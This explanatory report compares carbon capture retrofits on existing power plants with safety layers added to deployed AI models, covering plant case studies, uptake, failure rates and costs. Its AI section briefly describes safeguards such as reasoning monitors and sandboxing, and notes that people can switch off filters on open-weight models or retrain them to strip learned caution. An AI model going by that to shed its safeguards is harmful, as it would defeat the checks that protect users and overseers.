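# Carbon capture retrofits on existing power plants and what they predict for safety layers added to deployed AI models

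## What does it mean to retrofit a power plant or an AI model?

A retrofit is equipment or another measure that an owner adds to something already built and in use. Double glazing in an old house is a retrofit, and so is a carbon capture unit on a coal-fired power station that has run for thirty years without one. In a slightly looser sense, the word also covers a filter that an AI company places in front of a chatbot months after its public release. The alternative is a new build, a plant or model whose designers included the measure from the start.

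Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means separating carbon dioxide from exhaust or fuel gas and putting it underground. Governments have supported it for decades, yet only a handful of existing power plants have it. AI developers face a similar decision about safety measures, because their product already works and earns money, and some of the benefits of adding a measure go to people who don't pay for it. Does the low uptake of carbon capture on existing plants predict low uptake of safety measures on AI models already in use? And how does adding a measure later differ from building it in? The comparison is only a hypothesis, and an obvious reason to doubt it is that a chatbot, unlike a power station, is software that its developer may be able to change overnight.

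### How a plant makes power, and where capture attaches

A coal plant burns coal in a boiler to make high-pressure steam, which spins a turbine that drives a generator. Nearly all American coal plants use steam turbines, according to *Electricity in the United States*, an overview from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Some gas plants also use a boiler, while others burn the gas directly in a turbine that works much like a jet engine. A combined-cycle plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second. Most of the gas-fired capacity that US companies added in the decades before 2019 is combined-cycle, according to EIA survey data. In 2025 gas supplied about 41% of the electricity from large US plants and coal about 17%.

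Every plant that burns fuel produces flue gas, which is mostly nitrogen from the air and normally goes up the chimney. The National Petroleum Council's *Meeting the Dual Challenge* (2019), a study by an advisory body to the US energy secretary, uses figures of 12% carbon dioxide for coal flue gas and about 4% for flue gas from a combined-cycle gas plant. Post-combustion capture removes the carbon dioxide from this gas. Other methods treat the fuel beforehand or burn it in pure oxygen, which changes the combustion itself. Post-combustion capture leaves the boiler alone, so it is the usual choice for a retrofit.

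The standard technique is amine scrubbing, which uses a solution of certain amines (organic compounds containing nitrogen) in water. The solution binds carbon dioxide when cool and releases it when hot.

The plant first cools the flue gas to about 30 to 40 °C and sends it into the absorber, a large vessel full of metal packing with the amine solution running down over it. The solution takes up carbon dioxide, and the cleaned gas goes to the chimney. The loaded solution then passes to another vessel, the stripper, where steam heats it until the carbon dioxide comes off. After cooling, the solution returns to the absorber. In one design that the National Petroleum Council describes, which uses an amine called piperazine and a stripper at about 150 °C, gas enters the absorber with 12% carbon dioxide and leaves with 1.3%. The solution enters the absorber already carrying 0.26 molecules of carbon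 dioxide for each amine group and leaves carrying 0.40, so the plant has to pump, heat and cool a lot of liquid relative to the carbon dioxide it captures. Heat exchangers recover much of the heat, but not all of it.

The obvious source of steam for the stripper is the power plant itself. As much as 40% of the steam in the power cycle may go to the stripper instead of continuing through the turbine. The carbon dioxide must then be compressed to between 100 and 150 times atmospheric pressure, which takes electricity. The share of a plant's output that the capture equipment consumes is called its energy penalty. Oexmann, Kather and colleagues (2012) calculate in *Post-combustion CO2 capture* that in coal plants, regenerating the solvent accounts for roughly two thirds of the lost power and compression for a quarter.

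A carbon capture retrofit adds equipment between a power plant's boiler and its chimney, and it also alters the steam machinery that generates electricity. Supporters often call capture an end-of-pipe technology, which fairly describes only the first change. The Clean Air Task Force, an advocacy group, uses this description in *Unleashing technological potential through regulation* (2023) and compares capture to the scrubbers that remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust. Gibbins, Chalmers and colleagues (2011), in *Retrofitting CO₂ Capture to Existing Power Plants*, found a wide range of ways to connect capture to the steam cycles of existing coal and gas plants, at least in theory. An owner can also install a small gas turbine beside a coal plant to replace the power lost to capture and supply some of the heat it needs.

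*Q&A* (Gabbatiss, 2026), an explainer from the climate publication Carbon Brief, describes how captured carbon dioxide is usually stored. A pipeline or vehicle carries the compressed gas to a site where an operator injects it into a depleted oil field or a saline aquifer, a layer of deep rock soaked in salty water. Some captured gas goes instead to enhanced oil recovery, in which an oil company injects carbon dioxide into a field to push out more oil. Oil producers in the United States and Canada were doing this by the early 1970s, long before anyone captured carbon to protect the climate. The practice matters to plant owners because it gives them a buyer for the gas. A third label, CCUS, adds "utilisation" and covers products such as fertiliser and fuel, which may later release the carbon dioxide.

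A capture unit is of little use without a pipeline or ship to carry the carbon dioxide away and an underground site to store it. The power company may own neither the transport nor the storage.

### What a trained model is, and who can change it afterwards

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Each weight determines the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network loosely inspired by the brain. An algorithm sets the weights during training by repeatedly running examples through the network, comparing its output with the desired output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

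The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides building a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pre-training then exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training adjusts the model with further examples and feedback, often ratings from people, so that it answers usefully and declines some requests. Using the finished model does not change its weights, which stay the same until somebody trains it again.

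Customers usually use a system rather than a bare model. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Deploying a system means putting it to its intended use. A company can deploy a system purely for its own staff, but here "deployed model" means one that the public or paying customers already use.

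Who can change a model after that depends on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls or contracts. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and get answers back without receiving the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. There are several steps between complete secrecy and complete openness. Some developers of hosted models, for example, let customers fine-tune them (train them further on the customers' own examples), so people other than the developer can change even a hosted model.

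Retrofitting a hosted model is very different from retrofitting one with open weights. The developer of a hosted model can patch or withdraw it, and one change on the servers reaches every user. With open weights, the developer can publish an improved version, but the old copies stay wherever people have saved them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month. A developer can release a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worthwhile, but anyone running the model can trivially switch the filter off. Users can also retrain the model to remove the caution it learned in post-training, and thousands of text models modified for that purpose exist.

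Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model can still add safety layers to it, but the developer can no longer add them to copies that others run. For example, a company that downloads the model and offers it to customers from its own servers can put whatever layers it likes around it.

### The main kinds of safety layer

A safety layer is a measure that someone adds around or on top of a trained model to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, sort safeguards by when they apply: in training, when the model goes into a product, or afterwards, as people use it. Developers usually combine several, on the reasoning that one may catch what another misses. The main kinds that a developer or operator could add to a model already in use are these:

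- Content filters: a classifier, which is a smaller model or probe, judges whether a request or an answer is harmful, and the system blocks what it flags.
- Routing and output checks: the system sends risky requests down a separate path, or verifies an answer before releasing it.
- User monitoring: the developer looks for signs of misuse in people's conversations and can close their accounts.
- Reasoning monitors: software reads the working that a model writes out before its answer and looks for harmful plans.
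- Internal monitors: a probe examines the computations inside the network for signs of deception.
- Sandboxing: the operator restricts what an AI agent can touch, for instance by barring it from posting online.
- Human oversight: a person approves or overrides the system's decisions.
- Watermarks: the system hides a pattern in its text, images or sound so that others can detect where they came from.
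- Safety fine-tuning: the developer trains the model further to refuse harmful requests or resist attempts to trick it.

Safety fine-tuning is the only safeguard on the list that changes the model's weights. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a proposed framework for small language models, makes the same distinction and reserves the term "deployment-time safety" for interventions made while the model runs. Both kinds are retrofits if the model is already in use. The list excludes safeguards that act on the data a model learns from, because that learning happens before the model is in use.

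### Where a retrofit ends and a new build begins

For power plants, it is fairly clear what counts as a retrofit. *Glossary, acronyms and abbreviations* (Lloyd, Brewer and colleagues, 2005), compiled for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, defines a retrofit as a modification of existing equipment "to upgrade and incorporate changes after installation". This covers adding a capture unit to a working plant but not building a new plant designed with capture, even if it replaces an old one on the same site. Such a replacement is often the real alternative to a retrofit, and Gibbins and colleagues framed their whole study around when it is worth adding capture to an old plant rather than building a new one with it.

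A retrofit is harder to define for an AI model than for a power plant because models keep changing after deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze once it is certified, with AI systems, which continue to change through fine-tuning, new data and new tools. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note that safety engineers have traditionally treated the decision to deploy as the critical one and given later updates less scrutiny, a practice poorly suited to AI. A developer may therefore add a safety measure in a routine update without anyone calling it a retrofit.

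A safety measure can be treated as a retrofit if it is added to a model people were already using, whether the developer adds it around the model or retrains the model. If the developer leaves the old model unchanged and releases a successor that includes the measure, the successor is a new build, even if both have the same product name. Fine-tuning will make some cases hard to classify, because enough of it turns one model into another.

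Uptake is the share of existing plants, or of deployed models, that receive a given retrofit. The figure depends heavily on the denominator. Dividing by every fossil-fuel plant gives a lower figure than dividing by the plants where capture is practical, and Gibbins and colleagues considered only "suitable" plants. For AI, the difficulty is deciding what to count. One filter on a service that runs four models might count as one retrofit or four. An open-weight model might count as a single model or a million copies, each with its own operator.

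### Possible, installed, kept running

People who argue about retrofits often confuse three claims: that a retrofit can be done, that somebody has done it, and that it is working today. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the next.

The glossary by Lloyd and colleagues distinguishes technical potential, the emissions cut available from methods that have at least reached demonstration, from economic potential, the cut that would be cost-effective under prevailing conditions. A retrofit can be technically feasible for years without being cost-effective. CATF argues that even available, cost-effective pollution controls can go unused until a rule or an incentive leads the industry to install them. CATF has an interest in making this argument because it advocates such rules, but the distinction between cost-effectiveness and adoption holds whatever one thinks of the policy. The *International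 AI Safety Report 2026* gives much the same warning about AI, that the existence of an effective safeguard does not ensure safety, because developers differ in which safeguards they adopt and how they implement them.

Whether a power plant has carbon capture installed is a matter of record, though planned projects can be mistaken for installed ones. The Global CCS Institute, which promotes the technology, sorts projects into early development, advanced development, construction and operation, and only those in operation can capture anything. The institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) lists 113 operating projects, at industrial sites as well as power stations, with a combined capacity of 68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The institute cautions that capacity, which describes what the equipment could capture, is not the same as the amount captured.

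The gap exists because a capture unit needs steam, power and maintenance every day, and a power plant can generally make electricity without it. If the unit stops, the flue gas goes up the chimney as it did before the retrofit. Capture efficiency, the fraction of carbon dioxide that the unit separates from the gas it treats, can also mislead. A unit with 90% capture efficiency removes far less than 90% of the plant's yearly emissions if it is idle for half the year or treats only part of the exhaust.

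A safety layer can lapse in similar ways. A filter uses computing power on every request it checks, so its operator always has a reason to scale it back. A filter can also become outdated while still working as designed. Attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards and developers keep updating models in response, so last year's filter may miss this year's attacks. The person running a copy of an open-weight model may have removed the filter on the first day, and the developer would have no way of knowing.

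Safety layers are also harder for outsiders to observe than capture units. A capture unit is a large piece of industrial equipment, so its absence is hard to hide. Users can see a filter on a company's servers only when it blocks them, and AI developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. Any count of safety layers installed or running therefore depends heavily on what the companies choose to publish.

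## How many existing power plants have been fitted with carbon capture, and how well has it worked?

Only four coal power stations have been retrofitted with commercial-scale carbon capture: Boundary Dam in Canada, W.A. Parish in Texas, and Jinjie and Taizhou in China. The largest capture unit on any coal plant, at Huaneng's Longdong base in China, seems to have been built along with the plant rather than added later. A few gas plants also have capture, on a tiny scale. The equipment typically removes about 90% of the carbon dioxide that passes through it. But the two retrofits with long public records have captured much less than their owners planned, mostly because they spent so much time switched off.

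### The uptake figure

According to Power Magazine's *The Real Barriers to Power Sector Carbon Capture* (early 2026), about a dozen power facilities with CCS were in commercial operation worldwide. Five burn coal, three burn gas and two are geothermal. The gas plants can capture 54,000, 20,000 and 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The article names only the two largest coal plants, but the other three are presumably Boundary Dam, Taizhou and Jinjie.

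That count relies on data from October 2025, when the Global CCS Institute listed 77 operating projects across all industries. By July 2026 it listed 113, which may include a few more power plants. Those are unlikely to be big, because total capacity rose only from 64 to 68 million tonnes a year, or about 110,000 tonnes per added project.

Most of these capture units clean only part of the exhaust from one boiler, so counting plants overstates how widely carbon capture has been adopted. A fairer measure is the generating capacity whose exhaust goes through the equipment.

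| Coal unit | Capture began | Capacity (tonnes of CO₂ a year) | Generating capacity treated | Retrofit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Dam 3, Canada | 2014 | 1,000,000 | about 160 MW | Yes |
| Petra Nova (W.A. Parish 8), US | 2016–17 | 1,400,000 | 240 MW | Yes |
| Jinjie 1, China | 2021 | 150,000 | about 30 MW | Yes |
| Taizhou, China | 2023 | 500,000 | about 90 MW | Yes |
| Longdong (Zhengning 1), China | 2025 | 1,500,000 | about 270 MW | Probably not |

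The Chinese figures draw on Bongers's *China's impressive strides towards carbon capture, utilisation and storage (CCUS)*, a report for the coal industry's advisory board to the International Energy Agency. The estimate of 90 MW for Taizhou assumes the same ratio of tonnes to megawatts as at Longdong.

Together the five treat the exhaust from about 790 MW. The world has more than 2,000 GW of coal-fired capacity, so uptake is at most:

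790 MW ÷ 2,000,000 MW ≈ 0.04%

Without Longdong, retrofitted capacity totals 520 MW, or about 0.026% of coal capacity. Including gas plants roughly doubles the total fossil-fuel capacity but adds almost no retrofits, so the retrofitted share falls to around 0.01%.

Uptake would still be low if we counted only the plants where capture is practical. If only a tenth of the coal fleet were suitable, uptake among those plants would be about 0.3%.

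Power plants also lag behind other uses of carbon capture. Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, estimated that the sectors where companies have planned capture emit 21 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The 68 million tonnes of capacity now operating is about 0.3% of that, some eight times the share for coal power. The five coal units make up about 7% of the world's capture capacity.

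### Boundary Dam 3

Boundary Dam is a coal-fired power station near Estevan, Saskatchewan, owned by the provincial utility, SaskPower. In 2014 its Unit 3 became the first coal-fired generating unit in the world with full-scale carbon capture. The project cost about 1.5 billion Canadian dollars, including refurbishing the old unit. SaskPower later decided against retrofitting Units 4 and 5.

The capture equipment has never reached its design capacity of 1 million tonnes a year. SaskPower reported 442,126 tonnes for 2021. The best calendar year so far was 2024, with 848,388 tonnes, according to SaskPower's *BD3 Status Update* (2025). The best twelve-month period, which ended in August 2024, came to 900,967 tonnes by SaskPower's count. Capture fell to 721,239 tonnes in 2025. In January 2026, SaskPower reported that the equipment had captured 7,327,868 tonnes from 2014 to the end of 2025. That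 averages about 650,000 tonnes a year over eleven and a quarter years, or 65% of the design capacity.

In recent years, the main reason for the shortfall has been time offline. The design rate of a million tonnes a year works out at about 2,740 tonnes a day, and in 2024 the equipment captured roughly 2,730 tonnes on the days it ran. It was available 85% of the time, above SaskPower's target of 80%.

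The 2025 figures show this more starkly. On 11 April, SaskPower began a major overhaul that included changing the packing in the absorber towers. SaskToday's *CCS at Boundary Dam back online after prolonged, scheduled outage* reports that it ended on 8 July. SaskPower reported that the equipment was available less than 12% of the time in the second quarter and captured only 25,443 tonnes. The next quarter was the second best ever, at 236,512 tonnes, and SaskPower recorded 39 days above 3,000 tonnes.

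In the first quarter of 2026 the equipment ran almost without a break and captured 232,809 tonnes, according to SaskPower. Another maintenance outage began in late May, and SaskPower reported a lower total of 113,054 tonnes for the second quarter in its July bulletin. If the second half of 2026 matches the second half of 2025, the year will finish at about 815,000 tonnes.

Tonnes captured are a slightly unfair measure of the climate benefit, because an overhaul can also stop the generating unit, which then emits nothing. Emissions per unit of electricity avoid this problem. SaskPower's figures for Boundary Dam 3 were 364 tonnes of carbon dioxide per gigawatt-hour in the last quarter of 2024, 471 in the overhaul quarter of 2025 and 405 in the second quarter of 2026. A coal plant without capture emits roughly 1,000. Capture has therefore cut the emissions from the unit's electricity by roughly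 a half to two thirds, which is a large cut but well below the 90% that people usually associate with carbon capture.

### Petra Nova

Petra Nova is a carbon capture unit at the W.A. Parish power station, southwest of Houston. NRG Energy, which owns the station, originally co-owned the unit with the oil company JX Nippon. The fullest account of the unit's early years is Petra Nova Parish Holdings' *W.A. Parish Post-Combustion CO2 Capture and Sequestration Demonstration Project* (2020), the owners' final report to the US Department of Energy.

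NRG sized the project to supply enough carbon dioxide for oil production. In 2009 it applied for federal money to treat the exhaust from 60 MW of coal power. Simulations then showed that such a small unit would supply too little carbon dioxide to produce a meaningful amount of extra oil, whatever the size of the field. NRG quadrupled the design to 240 MW, which still treats only part of the exhaust from one of the station's coal units. An 81-mile pipeline carries the carbon dioxide to the West Ranch oil field.

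The whole project cost about $1 billion. About 60% paid for the capture equipment and its energy supply, and the rest covered start-up costs and Petra Nova's share of the pipeline and oil-field work. The Department of Energy contributed $195 million, lenders provided $250 million, and the owners paid the rest.

Petra Nova's capture equipment gets its electricity from a separate gas turbine and its steam from a boiler heated by the turbine's exhaust, rather than drawing either from the coal unit. The owners sized the turbine to meet the demand for steam, so it generated more electricity than the project needed. On two sample days in 2019, the project used about 35 MW and sold another 38 to 51 MW to the grid. This arrangement avoided an energy penalty on the coal unit, but it required burning more gas, and the capture equipment treated only the coal unit's exhaust. The gas unit had no backup,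 so capture stopped whenever it failed.

The owners aimed to capture 3.2 million short tons in two years (a short ton is 907 kg). They assumed the equipment would average 85% of its maximum output, so the target already allowed for some breakdowns. They captured about 2.3 million short tons in the first two years and 3.9 million (3.54 million metric tonnes) after three.

| Year | Planned capture (short tons) | Actual capture (short tons) | Actual as share of plan | Lost time (full-day equivalents) |
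|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,635,919 | 1,180,594 | 72% | 141 |
| 2018 | 1,392,300 | 1,122,050 | 81% | 152 |
| 2019 | 1,613,300 | 1,529,174 | 95% | 74 |

Over the three years, the equipment captured 92.4% of the carbon dioxide in the gas it processed, slightly above the 90% target. But it lost the equivalent of 367 full days of operation, a third of the period.

Faults and slowdowns in the capture equipment caused only 28% of the lost time. The gas unit accounted for 24%, the coal unit for 16% and the oil field for about 11%. Planned maintenance and bad weather, including Hurricane Harvey, made up nearly all the rest. Losses like these add up in any long chain of equipment because every part has to work at once. If four linked parts each work 92% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works only about 72% of the time.

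Some of Petra Nova's faults came from the coal plant it was attached to. The coal unit's existing sulphur scrubber let out more limestone slurry than the designers had expected. The slurry formed a hard scale on the capture unit's main fan, which began to vibrate and needed cleaning in 2017 and 2019. The project's own equipment also had faults. Heat exchangers leaked, and so did many of their replacements. The coolers on the carbon dioxide compressor contained unsuitable materials, and the new ones performed less well because they had to fit into the limited space around the compressor.

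The owners of the coal unit and the capture unit could also have conflicting interests. When electricity prices were low, the coal unit's owner had a financial reason to run it at minimum output, but that produced too little exhaust for the capture unit.

By 2019 most of these problems were under control, and Petra Nova nearly met its plan. NRG shut the capture unit in May 2020 because of mechanical problems and a collapse in oil prices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *JX Nippon restarts Petra Nova carbon capture plant in Texas* (2023). The coal plant could run without the unit and kept generating. NRG later sold its half share to JX Nippon for $3.6 million, less than 1% of half the original investment. JX Nippon restarted capture on 5 September 2023.

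NRG's *Petra Nova Carbon Capture Facility* describes the restarted plant as "fully operating at design capacity". This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it describes a rate rather than a yearly total. Petra Nova could also reach its design rate in 2017, yet it missed that year's plan by 28%.

### The Chinese units

China has added capture to existing coal plants more recently and on a smaller scale. At Jinjie, in Shaanxi Province, state-owned China Energy diverts 4–5% of one unit's exhaust to equipment that can capture 150,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The equipment passed a week-long trial in June 2021. Trucks carry most of the gas to oil producers, who inject it underground.

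The Taizhou retrofit, in Jiangsu Province, is over three times as large. China Energy built it quickly, starting construction in March 2022 and commercial operation in June 2023. Bongers reports that it had captured 300,000 tonnes of CO2 by October 2023, but gives the same total for January 2025. The earlier date is very unlikely to be right, because equipment that can capture 500,000 tonnes a year would capture only about 200,000 tonnes in five months. The later date implies that Taizhou ran at around 40% of capacity.

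A shortage of buyers may partly explain this. Taizhou has no storage site. Its carbon dioxide goes into products such as dry ice and shielding gas for welding, so most of it will soon reach the atmosphere. In 2019 the plant's researchers estimated that companies in Jiangsu wanted about 1 million tonnes a year, according to The Star's *Chinese energy giant strives for carbon neutrality, launching mega carbon capture project* (2023), but Bongers notes that demand is still limited and that cheaper sources of the gas could appear.

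Longdong is the biggest of the Chinese projects and the hardest to classify. China Huaneng Group, another state-owned company, announced in September 2025 that the capture unit had completed a 72-hour trial and entered operation (Zheng, 2025, *World's largest coal-fired carbon capture project in operation*). The unit can capture 1.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 27% of what one 1,000 MW coal unit at the Zhengning power station emits. About two thirds is meant for an oil field and a third for a saline aquifer some 3 km underground (Global CCS Institute, 2026, *CCS Facility Profile Huaneng Longdong Energy Base CCS*).

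The dates suggest that Longdong is not a retrofit. Huaneng approved the capture project in early 2022 and began building it in 2023. According to a Power Technology project listing, the Zhengning power station was itself still under construction, with commissioning expected in 2025. So Huaneng apparently committed to capture before the coal unit was in regular use. It is less clear whether the unit's designers planned for capture from the start or had to accommodate it partway through. Either way, Longdong is closer to a new build than to Boundary Dam, where SaskPower added capture to a unit that had been running for decades.

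Longdong is the strongest recent evidence that coal plants are adopting capture. Without it, capture capacity on retrofitted coal units falls from about 4.6 to 3.1 million tonnes a year, and two North American sites that began operating before 2018 account for nearly 80% of what remains.

The Chinese units also treat only a small share of the exhaust. China Energy is now studying the feasibility of treating all the exhaust from a 600 MW unit at Jinjie, which it expects would capture about 4 million tonnes of CO2 a year. That would be a much larger retrofit than the existing ones.

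### Success or failure?

Operators tend to describe these plants as successes. In March 2026, the International CCS Knowledge Centre, SaskPower and the research programme IEAGHG published a ten-year review of Boundary Dam 3. The Centre's announcement, *A Decade of CCS* (2026), describes "continuous optimization" and "successful adoption", and presents the lessons as useful for later projects. Petra Nova's owners also concluded that they had proved the technology at commercial scale, but conceded that the economics were challenging.

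The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), a think tank, argues that carbon capture has mostly served the oil industry. In *Carbon capture decarbonisation pipe dream*, it estimated that about three quarters of captured carbon dioxide, or 28 million of 39 million tonnes a year, is injected into oil fields to extract more oil. It also objected that the extra oil causes more emissions.

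The operators are right that performance improved. Boundary Dam 3 captured nearly twice as much in 2024 as in 2021, and Petra Nova went from 72% of its plan to 95% in two years. One would hope for such gains from early versions of a technology, and the outage tables don't show that amine scrubbing fails to work on coal exhaust.

IEEFA's description of the whole industry also fits the five coal plants quite well. Only Taizhou sends none of its captured CO2 to an oil field. The link to oil is clearest at Petra Nova, which was sized for an oil field and closed partly because the oil price fell.

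Extra emissions from enhanced oil recovery reduce Petra Nova's climate benefit considerably but don't eliminate it. The project produced about 4.2 million barrels of oil in its first three years. Burning that oil releases about 1.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at roughly 0.43 tonnes per barrel, compared with the 3.5 million tonnes captured. The climate benefit therefore shrinks by about half if none of the oil would otherwise have been produced, and by less if some of it replaced oil from elsewhere. This estimate leaves out emissions from the gas turbine and from running the oil field.

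### The projects that never ran

Most projects never began operating, so looking only at working plants overstates how successful carbon capture has been. Three studies have tried to measure how many projects failed.

Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage*, selected 149 projects meant to store at least some of their carbon dioxide from a US government database of more than 300 projects worldwide. Developers had ended or indefinitely paused more than 100 of the 149. More than 70% of projects at gas-processing plants succeeded, since separating carbon dioxide is an established part of that business, but close to 90% of the proposed capacity in the power sector was never built.

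Kazlou and colleagues built a database of commercial carbon capture projects since 1972, excluding those below 100,000 tonnes a year. They calculated the failure rate by dividing the capacity of failed projects by the capacity of all planned ones. It was 88% overall and more than 90% for electricity projects. For comparison, they calculated a 45% failure rate for American nuclear plants planned between 1972 and 1982, a period known for cancellations.

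Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) studied 263 projects from 1995 to 2018 using a hazard model, a statistical method that estimates how the risk of failure at any given time depends on a project's features. They counted a project as failed if its developers ended it or put it on hold. Each additional million tonnes of yearly capacity raised the risk of failure by nearly 50%. If that effect compounds, a 4-million-tonne project like the one under study at Jinjie would face about four times the risk of one the size of Taizhou. This may help explain why so many of the retrofits that were built treat only part of the exhaust.

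The three results agree well but are not fully independent, because the researchers relied on overlapping public records. According to the supplement to *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, Kazlou and colleagues filled gaps in existing lists by searching Google for each country's projects and checking the first three pages of results. Projects that developers dropped quietly would be easy to miss, so the true failure rate could be even higher. But some projects counted as failures were little more than announcements and cost almost nothing. The studies also mix retrofits with new plants, such as Kemper in Mississippi, so none gives a failure rate for retrofits alone.

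These failure rates cover only owners who announced a project. Most coal plant owners never announced one, and the 0.026% uptake figure includes them too.

To explain why projects failed, Abdulla and colleagues scored 39 American projects on twelve attributes, from capital cost to public opposition, and compared two statistical models with the judgement of 14 experts. Credible revenues, credible incentives, capital cost and the readiness of the technology were among the most important attributes under every method. The sample overrepresents successful projects because the study could include only those with enough documentation. Developers had built 20 of the 39, a far higher share than globally. Still, the finding about revenues matches what happened at Petra Nova, where the equipment was running better than ever when the revenue disappeared.

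Across all industries, the failure rate of carbon capture projects seems to have fallen. Kazlou and colleagues calculated that if the plans announced by 2022 failed at the historical rate of 88%, the world would have about 70 million tonnes of yearly capacity in 2030. It already had 68 million in July 2026, with another 56 million under construction. The total of 124 million is closer to their alternative estimate of 110 million, which assumes a failure rate of 76%.

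But the 76% estimate assumes that each industry's historical failure rate will continue, and it accounts for the smaller share of power plants in newer plans. Progress in line with that estimate is therefore no evidence that power projects have become more likely to succeed. Power Magazine reports 93 projects in the power and heat category, most of them still in development. If nine in ten fail, as in the past, fewer than ten will ever operate. Data centres have given developers a new reason to consider gas plants with capture, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that this interest had not yet done much to reduce the obstacles to such projects. Many of those gas plants would also be new, so fitting them with capture would not cut emissions from the thousands of units already running.

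## What does capture cost an existing plant, and is it cheaper in a new one?

Adding capture to an old coal plant more than doubles the cost of its electricity and cuts its output by about a quarter. Capture costs roughly a tenth less per tonne of carbon dioxide when it is built into a new coal plant. That modest saving has not made new plants with capture common, and the most expensive failure in the field, Kemper in Mississippi, was a new plant.

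The best figures for comparing retrofits with new plants come from the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL), part of the US Department of Energy. In *Eliminating the Derate of Carbon Capture Retrofits* (a derate is a loss of output), Buchheit, Zoelle and colleagues (2023) modelled a 650 MW coal plant in the American Midwest. They assumed that the plant was paid off and had clear space beside it, and that the new equipment would run for 30 years. Few real plants meet all these conditions, so the study's costs, given in 2018 dollars, are closer to a best case than an average.

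### Where the cost arises

Steam in a coal plant passes through turbine sections at high, intermediate and low pressure. A capture unit usually takes its steam just before the low-pressure section, which then generates less electricity. In the NETL model, this cuts the turbine's output from 688 to 588 MW. Compressors, pumps and fans use another 55 MW. The plant can therefore sell only 495 MW instead of 650, although it burns exactly as much coal as before:

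Energy penalty = (650 − 495) ÷ 650 ≈ 24%

That works out at about 330 kWh of lost electricity for each tonne captured.

The penalty is smaller for gas plants than for coal plants because they emit less than half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity, so there is less to capture. *Cost and Performance of Retrofitting NGCC Units for Carbon Capture* (Schmitt, Homsy and colleagues, 2023) models a combined-cycle gas plant in which capture cuts output by 12%, from 727 to 641 MW.

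Supekar and Skerlos (2015) calculated that a coal retrofit lowers a plant's efficiency by 11.3 to 22.9 percentage points, depending on the heat source, compared with 9.2 points in the NETL model. They acknowledged that their figures were well above others in the literature. In *Holy Grail of Carbon Capture Continues to Elude Coal Industry*, a critical report for IEEFA, Schlissel and Wamsted (2018) wrote that capture and compression at Boundary Dam 3 use about 45 MW of the unit's 150 MW gross output, or 30%.

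An owner can avoid the lost output by burning gas to run the capture unit, as at Petra Nova. When Buchheit and colleagues added a gas turbine to their coal plant, it supplied all the steam and raised total output to 864 MW. Electricity then cost $70 per MWh instead of $87. But the up-front cost rose from $904 million to $1,278 million, and the share of carbon dioxide captured across the whole site fell from 90% to 71%, because the capture unit didn't treat the turbine's exhaust.

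The modeled basic retrofit costs $904 million, or about $1.4 million per megawatt of original capacity. Petra Nova's capture equipment and energy supply cost roughly $600 million for 240 MW, or $2.5 million per megawatt. Some of the difference comes from Petra Nova being an early project and some from its gas turbine, but the modeled retrofit is clearly cheaper than the one Petra Nova's owners built.

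Connecting the equipment also requires shutting the plant temporarily. At typical output and a power price of $30 per MWh, a three-month shutdown would cost the model plant about $36 million in sales, partly offset by savings on coal, which is small compared with the $904 million. Buchheit and colleagues left the effect of a long shutdown for later work.

Finally, the captured carbon dioxide has to be transported and stored. NETL's gas study assumes this costs $10 a tonne, and the coal figures are similar. That is reasonable if a pipeline and a storage site are nearby, but an owner who has to pay for the first pipeline in a region could pay much more. Kemper's 61-mile pipeline cost $141 million, according to Schlissel and Wamsted. They also report that existing American pipelines carried about 68 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the country's coal plants emitted nearly 1.2 billion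 tonnes in 2017.

In the basic coal retrofit, the cost of electricity rises from $36.80 to $86.60 per MWh. The increase of $49.80 breaks down roughly as follows:

| Source of the added cost | $ per MWh |
|---|---|
| Buying and installing the equipment | 18.9 |
| Spreading the plant's existing costs over less electricity | 11.5 |
| Extra maintenance, chemicals, staff, taxes and insurance | 9.8 |
| Transport and storage | 9.6 |

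The energy penalty is the best-known drawback of carbon capture, but it directly accounts for less than a quarter of the added cost. Capture would still be expensive even with a solvent that needed no steam.

### The cost of a tonne

To compare plants, analysts usually work out the cost of each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided:

Cost of CO₂ avoided = (power cost with capture − power cost without) ÷ (emissions per MWh without capture − emissions per MWh with capture)

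The model coal plant emits 0.812 tonnes per MWh before the retrofit and 0.107 afterwards. So the cost is:

(86.6 − 36.8) ÷ (0.812 − 0.107) ≈ $71 a tonne

The retrofitted plant captures about 0.96 tonnes of CO2 for every MWh it sells, but it avoids only 0.71 because it now burns more coal per MWh. Dividing the same added cost by tonnes captured instead of tonnes avoided makes capture look cheaper, at $52 per tonne.

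The same formula works for a new plant, if the comparison is with a new plant that lacks capture. Here are the results for coal and gas, all at 90% capture and in 2018 dollars:

| | Coal retrofit | New coal plant | Gas retrofit | New gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with capture (MW) | 495 | 650 | 641 | 645 |
| Efficiency with capture | 29.4% | 30.2% | 47.3% | 47.6% |
| Power cost without capture ($/MWh) | 37 | 64 | 33 | 43 |
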